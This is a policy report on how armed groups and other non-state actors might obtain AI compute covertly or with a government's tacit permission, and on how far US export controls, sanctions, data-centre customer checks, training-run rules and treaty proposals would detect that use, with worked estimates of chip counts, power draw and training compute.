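# Detecting covert or tacitly permitted use of AI compute by non-state actors

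## What is AI compute, and what counts as covert or tacitly permitted use?

AI compute is the processing power used to train, adapt and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres that a few companies own, and some governments restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. Armed groups, militia-linked companies and criminal networks could still try to get compute covertly, by hiding from suppliers and governments, or could get it with tacit permission, when a government knows about them and does nothing. How hard either is to detect depends on facts such as how many chips a job needs and whose records those chips appear in.

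### Chips, clusters and rented machines

Most current AI models are neural networks, whose computation is largely multiplication and addition, repeated an enormous number of times. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. People also call Nvidia's chips GPUs (graphics processing units), because they descend from chips for drawing images.

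The H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, has become the usual yardstick. It costs about $25,000 on average, a figure that Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion. Public price lists for complete H100 servers come to roughly $35,000 per chip, so an eight-chip machine costs around $280,000. Few private individuals could afford that, but many organisations with their own income could.

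Operators connect servers through fast networks into a cluster, which works on a job as if it were one machine. A data centre is a building that supplies power and cooling to a cluster, but a cluster can span more than one building. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any compute that works as a single system, and adds that developers usually keep the chips together because communication over distance is inefficient.

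Users can also get compute without owning chips. Most AI development runs on machines that developers rent remotely "in the cloud", a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China. The company that holds the chips and the customer who uses them may be in different countries. Renting moves no hardware across a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this as one weakness of compute controls, because developers can avoid checks that depend on a chip's location or on shipping records by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

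### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Training creates a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers (its "weights") until its outputs improve. This is the most compute-intensive part of development. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, for example on a particular language or task, and usually needs much less compute. Inference, or running the model, means giving it inputs and collecting its outputs.

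Inference takes up most of the industry's compute because so many people use the popular models at once, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and skip the training. The distinction between training and inference is probably the most important one for a non-state actor, since rules aimed at large training runs would never apply to someone who only runs a downloaded model.

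### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine:

total FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds of work

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that AI tolerates well. According to the small print on the data sheet, this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the calculation. Without it, the speed is half that, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hundred H100s at full speed would therefore perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, and a thousand would do the same in three. Real jobs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data. Legal and proposed thresholds include limits on total FLOP, which apply to a big job however slowly it runs, and limits on FLOP per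 second, which apply to a fast site regardless of its workload.

Sites contain different chips, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses this definition:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a thousand of them count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on on-paper specifications. It is least accurate for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A site with new chips may therefore run models better than its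 H100-equivalent count suggests.

For electricity there is a convenient rule of thumb: one H100-equivalent needs about 1 kilowatt (kW), including its share of the server. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work with this ratio, so that 100 H100-equivalents draw 100 kW and 10,000 draw 10 megawatts (MW). For actual H100s the rule is somewhat low. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, and Nvidia gives a maximum of about 10.2 kW for a server with eight of them, or nearly 1.3 kW each. The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes also includes cooling and other losses in the building:

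site power = chip rating × number of chips × 1.82 (rest of the server) × building overhead

An H100 accounts for about 1.45 kW at peak, assuming an overhead factor of 1.14, the average for specialised AI data centres in 2023. Newer chips need less power for the same computation, because energy efficiency doubles roughly every 2.7 years. An estimate of one kilowatt per H100 is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 kW site from a 10 MW one, which is its main use.

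### Why compute looks like a good point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public, but compute is physical. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties: authorities can detect it, suppliers can deny people access to it, its quantity can be measured, and very few firms make it. Their case is strong for the largest developers. For a small, hidden user, each property has to be examined separately, because the four do not all weaken in the same way at smaller scales.

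Small scale affects detection most. Sastry and colleagues describe machines with tens of thousands of accelerators, such as an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) conclude that authorities should track chips instead of data centres, noting that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW and that many existing data centres have that much power to spare.

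Whoever holds AI chips can exclude others from using them, regardless of the number of chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents one chip as easily as one who rents a thousand. But once an armed group has the hardware in its own building, the group decides who gets access and can shut out inspectors.

People can measure compute capacity by counting chips, whose speeds are known, if they know where the chips are. Finer methods use sampling and approximation to estimate what a known site has been computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect such methods to have trouble telling a small violation from statistical noise.

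That leaves the supply chain, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing them, and three firms make most of the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that control at this stage does not depend on the size of the eventual site, because every new chip starts from the same few factories. This seems right for new accelerators under a full tracking system, but the argument doesn't cover accelerators that buyers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the existing stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and it has grown since. A group with 100 H100-equivalents would hold less than 1/150,000 of that stock.

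So two of the four properties still hold at small scale: an honest supplier can exclude the group, and hardware manufacturing is concentrated. Both apply before the hardware reaches the group.

The focus on large sites is partly deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance, partly to protect privacy. Baker and colleagues consider only thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because covering anything smaller could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Both groups acknowledge that this leaves some risks uncovered. Baker and colleagues are not sure that a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous, and Sastry and colleagues expect that specialised military AI, which may need little compute, will call for other kinds of control. An armed group's most plausible uses are among the small-scale ones that both proposals leave out.

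### Who counts as a non-state actor

A non-state actor is a group, company or person that is not an organ of a state, even if it has ties to one. A militia-linked entity is a company or body that an armed group owns, controls or directs. Such an entity may also hold official status, for instance as a registered contractor with government customers.

The awkward cases are armed groups that draw salaries from a state and also act outside its command, as some factions of Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces do. The payroll shows who pays such a group, which is a different matter from who gives it orders. It makes more sense to classify the particular use. Suppose the government's chain of command tells a brigade to run a translation model: that is use by the state. If the brigade's leaders rent the same machines through a company they own, for purposes the government never ordered, they are acting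 as a non-state actor, even if the state pays for the building and the guards. (Whether international law would still treat the brigade as part of the state is a separate question.)

### Covert use, tacit permission and four situations

Use is covert when the user hides it from the supplier, the host state or outside verifiers. It is tacitly permitted when the state knows of it and could act against it, but allows it without formal approval. Use is therefore not tacitly permitted if the government is unaware of the site, or if it knows but cannot act because it has lost control of the territory. The two categories overlap, as when a host government knowingly allows a site that the user hides from the foreign chip maker.

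The table sorts the possibilities by who is deceiving whom.

| Situation | What happens | Who holds the evidence | Who has a reason to conceal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceived supplier** | The user gives a chip seller or cloud provider a false identity, owner or purpose. | The supplier, in its sales, payment and usage records, perhaps without realising it. Banks and company registries hold other parts. | The user and its front companies. The supplier has a weaker motive: it may prefer not to look closely at a paying customer. |
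| **Colluding supplier** | The supplier knows who the user is, and the two mislead the state together. | The supplier and the user, plus their employees. Outsiders hold fragments: the chip maker, shippers, banks, the electricity company. | The user and the supplier, who both face penalties. |
| **Tolerating state** | Officials know of the use and could stop it, but do not act. | The state's own agencies, such as the police, customs or the electricity authority. The supplier may hold records too. | The user, officials who profit from the group or fear it, and a government that wants to avoid sanctions or embarrassment. |
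| **Supplying state** | A ministry or state company passes chips or computing time to the group through an intermediary. | The state body and the intermediary. The foreign seller has papers that name a legitimate government buyer. | All parties to the transfer, including the state. |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Most documented diversion of AI chips served buyers in China, and it is mainly relevant to the two situations in which a private supplier is deceived or complicit. For a state that tolerates or supplies an armed group, the closest precedents come from telecommunications contracts and protected cryptocurrency mining, so the entries about AI compute in those rows are inferences.

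When a supplier has been deceived, at least one honest party has good records, and the problem is getting that party to look at them. If the supplier is colluding, investigators lose that advantage and have to reconstruct what happened from banks, shippers and former employees. When a state tolerates the use, somebody in government may have found the site long ago, so an outsider would have to prove what officials knew and that they could have acted.

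Baker and colleagues look for verification methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, but they focus on computing on the scale of thousands of chips. A government that passes fifty chips to a militia is hiding something much smaller, possibly inside a data centre it has openly declared, where a satellite image would show nothing wrong.

An arrangement can also move between rows. If a cloud provider discovers a customer's real identity but keeps the account open and files the same paperwork as before, it changes from a deceived supplier to a colluding one, even though no chips have moved and electricity use is the same.

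## How is access to AI compute monitored and controlled now?

No single authority tracks an AI chip from the factory to its final user. The US government licenses the export, the seller checks the buyer's name, the importing country may control re-export, and data-centre operators are supposed to know who rents the chip. The US government tightened several of these checks in November 2026, mainly to target Chinese companies. The new rules cover armed groups largely as a side effect, because Iraq, Lebanon and Libya are on the same US list of arms-embargoed countries as China.

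| Check | Who performs it | What they can see | What triggers it | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Export licence** | US Bureau of Industry and Security | The application: buyer, destination, chip type, quantity | A controlled chip bound for one of about 45 countries, or for a company from an arms-embargoed country | Little, before the chip leaves |
| **Sanctions screening** | Sellers, banks, cloud providers | Names, plus ownership papers if they ask | Any transaction | Honest company registers |
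| **End-user statement** | The buyer writes it; the seller and licensing officers read it | What the buyer declares | A licence application or a seller's request | Help in verifying it |
| **Post-shipment visit** | US officials, sometimes local inspectors | The machines present on the day | Officials' choice or suspicion | Permission to enter |
| **Re-export permit** | The state where the chips are | Customs declarations and shipping manifests | Chips leaving the country | Almost everything |
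| **Cloud customer check** | The data-centre operator, whose findings the chip seller must collect | Customers' identity and ownership | Chip sales to data centres; a licence is needed above a set amount of rented compute | Little if the operator is honest |
| **Training-run notification** | The developer, reporting on itself | The developer's own count of operations | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU | Legal reach over the developer |

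### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips and of servers that contain them. Its rules also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers between users within a country. A controlled chip remains under US rules even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

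Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's destination and recipient. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), about 40 destinations were restricted before November. An interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other firms' summaries omit. Shipments to recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on them.

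The second test is the buyer's origin. Under a requirement dating from November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. Later changes left the requirement's status unclear until the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed it on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In the same guidance, the agency told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

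For militia-linked companies, the list of embargoed destinations matters more than the rules about China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Libya among those destinations. An Iraqi contractor therefore needs a licence to order accelerators for Baghdad because of the destination, and to order them for an office in another country because of its headquarters. A front company with a nominal owner elsewhere would pass the headquarters test on paper, and any licence application it had to make would show that owner's name.

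The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 caused the confusion that BIS had to clear up. The rule would have divided the world into tiers and required licences almost everywhere, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the November rule formally rescinded it. The withdrawal probably changed little for small buyers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without a licence, many times what an armed group would need to run a downloaded model.

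Chips that require an export licence can still be approved for sale, as the policy on Nvidia's H200 shows. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have since 15 January reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial, provided that the chip stays below two limits, on processing performance and memory speed. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) lists certifications that applicants must supply, including one on safeguards for customer checks and remote access. The Bureau also requires the Chinese purchaser to have its own procedures for screening customers, so the buyer does part of the checking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce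 Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Names, owners and terrorism sanctions

Before a sale, the exporter checks the parties against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Entity List of companies that need special licences and the Treasury Department's list of people and organisations under sanctions. The exporter sees a name, an address and whatever papers it has asked for. A militia's new subsidiary will not produce a match if nobody has listed it.

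BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the export restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies in which they hold at least 50% in total (for example, one holding 30% and another 20%). Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that the rule also covers companies owned by parties under terrorism, narcotics and criminal-network sanctions, so it is relevant well beyond China. But Washington suspended the rule under a trade truce, in exchange for Beijing pausing its restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension runs until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says exporters must still investigate when they know that a listed party owns part of a buyer but don't know how much.

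Even once it applies, the rule will depend on ownership. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) points out that a company escapes automatic coverage if listed parties run it through board seats or management rights but own less than half of it. This is a serious limitation for militia-linked entities, because a commander who gives orders to a company's director may not appear among its shareholders.

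Terrorism sanctions, by contrast, apply to the group itself. Executive Order 13224, signed in September 2001, allows the US government to designate people and organisations that commit or support terrorism. Designation freezes their property under US jurisdiction and prohibits Americans from dealing with them, including by providing services. The United States has used the order against Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iraqi militia, among many others. The Treasury applies its own long-standing 50% rule to these sanctions, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule doesn't affect it.

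The order has no compute threshold. Renting a designated group even one chip for an hour is a service, which an American cloud provider has to refuse. This makes sanctions the only control in the table that applies to the smallest plausible uses by an armed group, wherever the group is based. But sanctions don't cover armed groups or criminal networks that nobody has designated. The order's direct prohibitions bind Americans, so the main risk to a foreign data centre that serves a designated group is losing its American suppliers and banks. Export law extends somewhat further, since a foreign company may need a US licence to re-export American-controlled goods to a designated terrorist group.

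### Declarations and visits

An end-user statement is the buyer's signed account of who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. Officials may require one with a licence application, and sellers can ask for one at any sale. It contains only what the buyer chose to write. Its value is mostly legal, since prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement. A careful seller can also compare the statement with later orders.

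BIS officers can also inspect equipment in person through end-use checks, either before the agency grants a licence or after delivery. Inspectors can check whether the machines match the shipping papers and have been installed, but they cannot tell by looking at the servers who is using them remotely. The officers have no power of entry abroad, so they need the cooperation of both the host government and the owner.

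Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, the agency can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes further American exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. This is one of the few controls designed for an uncooperative state. But it affects only future purchases, and a group that already has fifty working accelerators may not need more for years.

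Local officials also visit data centres, but with different aims. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry acknowledged checks at data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant. Speedmatrix is the local arm of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of diverting chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, the ministry said any such visits were regular monitoring of the sector and should not be taken as clearing the company.

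### Malaysia's permit for onward shipment

Malaysia is the best-documented case of a host state trying to control chips after they arrive. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for anyone sending high-performance AI chips of American origin out of the country, including chips in transit. The trade ministry can check compliance against customs declarations and shipping manifests. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes this procedure in the Megaspeed affair, where the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not proceed without documents showing who had re-exported what.

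The permit applies to chips leaving Malaysia. The country requires no licence to import AI chips and, as The Straits Times also reports, has not required data centres to disclose their users. A chip can therefore change hands within the country without the ministry finding out. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari was asked on 12 November about investigating Speedmatrix, and said that if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". On 1 December he told Parliament that officials did not know who was importing the chips and had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

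The US government should now have some of that information. Licence applications for Malaysia will identify buyers, and the monthly reports for American-owned recipients must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the date. It is unclear whether BIS will share any of it. Singapore's authorities said they had received only limited help from the United States in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed.

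Malaysia plans to make data-centre operators disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the GPU disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls, and that the government expects to table its data-centre bill in 2027. The electricity figures could let an inspector notice a site that draws much more power than its declared chips need. But a militia's machines inside a large declared site would probably use too little of the site's power to be noticed, and a site built from uncontrolled gaming GPUs would have no chips to declare.

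### Renting compute

Until recently, US export law mostly did not cover rented compute. BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the service was not an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access in the same way as physical exports, with licences and penalties. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

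BIS went ahead without the new law. Its November rule requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives companies from Macau or embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so the threshold works out as follows:

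TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review also gives 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, as the number needed to exceed the limit. Operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work, because BIS adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads. Based on the power figures in the previous section, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 MW. This is far below the size at which outsiders can reliably find a site, which is an advantage of a rule that relies on business records. The threshold is still high for an armed group, since a customer with 100 H100s would use 13% of the allowance.

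An older control may cover some of these smaller customers. BIS now says that its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" from an embargoed country also applies when that entity is the main remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its compute. Because the test has no minimum quantity, it would seem to cover a small site built mainly to serve one militia-linked Iraqi company, but not the same company renting the same number of chips in a very large data centre.

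Under the new rule, a chip seller must now obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer findings to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. These must include whether persons from embargoed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. This requirement is wider than the suspended Affiliates Rule because it includes control. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers indirect access, where a customer from an unrestricted country trains or supplies models for a company from a restricted one.

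The duty continues after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. If the operator later starts to serve restricted customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which would be of little use to an armed group.

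The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, because the agency itself supported a bill to give it such power. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

The most relevant measure for those data centres is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report when a foreign customer trains a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The identity check would apply to ordinary accounts, so unlike the November rule, it would cover someone renting only a few chips. Without such a rule, American providers have to comply with sanctions, but any further checks are voluntary.

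Private contracts impose some controls. Nvidia requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to supply some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The cap addresses a foreign policy concern about China and would not restrict a small Lebanese or Libyan customer. The rules also rely on information that many operators lack. Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, said that colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other firms' servers, may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Confidentiality agreements also bind most operators.

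### Large training runs

The final type of check depends on the size of the job. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law does not require developers to announce a training run in advance.

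Both laws depend on the developer to count its own operations and come forward. That is reasonable for a company with customers and lawyers in Europe or California, but a group that is hiding would not file, and it would rarely reach the thresholds anyway. At full theoretical speed, 100 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 16 years to perform 10²⁶. Even 757 H100s, the most the new American rule allows without a licence, would need 77 days to perform 10²⁵, and considerably longer at realistic speeds.

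Adapting someone else's model is also mostly exempt. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

### Staff and money

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, enough to buy around 7,600 H100s at the average price of $25,000. That budget had to cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2023 the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five newly restricted countries. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, too many for one officer to visit regularly, even as a full-time job.

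The Megaspeed case suggests how long enforcement can take, even against a large and conspicuous target. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made Megaspeed famous. A buyer of fifty chips would be much harder for investigators to notice, and they would have less reason to prioritize it.

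The November rule adds to BIS's workload, with more licence applications, monthly reports, and customer records from data centres around the world. Sellers and operators do much of the checking. They have staff for it, but they also have an interest in completing the sale. Larger budgets would help BIS audit them but would not give its officers the right to enter buildings in other countries.

### When the host state is tolerant

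Checks that the host state performs or has to permit are the first to fail. Requiring a re-export permit has no effect if customs officers let shipments through without one, and nobody can visit a site if the state refuses access. Failures in company registers are harder to notice. If officials accept a false name for a company's owner, even a foreign seller who checks the register carefully will get false information from a source that looks authoritative.

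Transfers inside a country are the hardest for outsiders to see. If a ministry hands licensed accelerators to a militia's company, the transfer may need a new licence under American law, but there is no border crossing to alert anyone. The ministry's end-user statement may even have been true when it was signed.

Checks made outside the host state are more reliable because they don't need its cooperation. BIS can refuse a licence before the chips leave, and a foreign cloud provider can close an account. Washington can also put pressure on the host state itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. Such threats would matter to Malaysia, which wants data-centre investment. But a government that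 depends on a militia for security might well decide that confronting the group is riskier than facing US penalties.

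## How much compute would a non-state actor use?

A non-state actor would probably use very little compute. The public evidence shows armed groups using AI for propaganda, translation and research, which takes a laptop and an internet connection. A group that wanted to run its own model could do so on a single server. Training a model from scratch would take far more hardware, and a group has little reason to do it while good models are free to download.

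### What armed groups have done with AI

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) includes a report on the second half of 2025 by the Monitoring Team, experts who track Al-Qaida and Islamic State for the Council. The team found that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI, primarily in propaganda, but did not consider this a "step change in capability". Groups used AI-enhanced translation to quickly reach audiences in several languages. In Somalia, Al-Shabaab used AI together with encrypted messaging and satellite phones to protect its operations and avoid interception. The team doesn't name the tools in either case, and it relies on what governments choose to tell it.

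*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives more specific examples. Islamic State's Khorasan branch has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023, and it made deepfake news bulletins after the Crocus City Hall attack in Moscow in March 2024. A group affiliated with Al-Qaida has offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleged that the main accused in the Delhi bombing of November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. No court had yet tested the allegation, which came from a charge sheet.

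The Delhi case clearly involves a commercial chatbot. There seems to be no public case of an armed or extremist group running AI on accelerators it controls. Such cases could have gone unreported, because accounts of AI propaganda rarely identify the software used. Some of the propaganda may come from open models running on a personal laptop. This use creates no customer record, and investigators would probably learn of it only by seizing the machine.

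Islamic State's current structure also makes a large private site less likely, because a dispersed group has less use for a fixed building full of servers than a militia with territory and a payroll. An official presenting the Secretary-General's twenty-third report on Islamic State told the Security Council that counter-terrorism operations had reduced the group's ability to direct operations centrally and that it was increasingly dispersed (United Nations, 2026).

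### From a chatbot to a training run

The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates for different kinds of use. It assumes roughly 1 kW per H100, and the training rows also assume 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Use | What it takes besides chips | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial service** | An account | None of the group's own | Tens of watts, for a laptop |
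| **Running an open-weight model** | A download and some technical skill | One gaming GPU to a few dozen accelerators | Under 1 kW to a few tens of kW |
| **Fine-tuning** | Suitable examples and more skill | One to a few dozen, for hours or days | About 1 kW to a few tens of kW |
| **Training a small model from scratch** | Trillions of words of text and an experienced team | About 100 for a month | About 100 kW |
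| **Training at the EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP)** | The same, with a larger team | About 2,900 for 100 days | About 3 MW |
| **Training at California's threshold (10²⁶ FLOP)** | The same, with a much larger team | About 29,000 for 100 days | About 29 MW |

For running a model, memory usually sets the minimum number of chips. The weights have to fit:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

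At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 H100s, which takes two eight-chip servers. Both models also need memory for the conversation.

Beyond that minimum, the number of chips depends on how many people use the model at once. A media office that translates a weekly magazine would leave one server idle most of the time. Fraud could need much more compute. Researchers at Brookings, another think tank, expect automated scams to let a few people reach millions of victims, though their article is mostly a forecast. Holding thousands of conversations at once could keep many servers busy, so a criminal network may use more compute than an insurgent group.

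The compute that fine-tuning needs follows from a standard approximation for training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Adapting the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 books, takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s would do this in under four hours at the same 40% utilisation. Updating every weight of such a model needs more memory than eight H100s have, but common shortcuts avoid this by training only a small set of added weights.

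Renting compute changes none of these quantities, but the group's electricity use then takes place at the provider's site, mixed with that of other customers.

### One hundred H100s for a month

Suppose a militia-linked company has 100 H100s and trains a model on them for 30 days. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Assume that the chips achieve 40% of that in practice:

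100 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²³ FLOP

The chips would draw about 100 kW and use about 72,000 kWh over the month, a load that is hard to distinguish from an ordinary business's. Buying them in complete servers would cost around $3.5 million at list prices. Renting them for the month would cost $216,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

For that money the company could train something like the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Meta trained that model's 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, which works out at about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Anyone can download it and much better successors for free, so the company would probably have little reason to spend a month recreating it unless it wanted a specialised model for something other than text.

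The run would amount to a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's.

### Lower limits in treaty proposals

Some proposed international agreements set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and co-authors (November 2025), would monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP and prohibit them above 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table converts the limits on speed into numbers of H100s, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each.

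| Proposal | Training: monitoring or licence from | Training: ban above | Site: monitoring or licence from | Site: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scher and co-authors** | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | None given |
| **Miotti and colleagues** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| **Aguirre** | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |

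The month-long run of 10²³ FLOP falls in the middle of the band that Scher and co-authors would monitor. The 100 H100s would reach the bottom of that band in about three days and the top in about nine and a half months. Miotti and colleagues' proposal would not require a licence for the run, but the site would be right at the licensing limit. The other two proposals would not affect the company.

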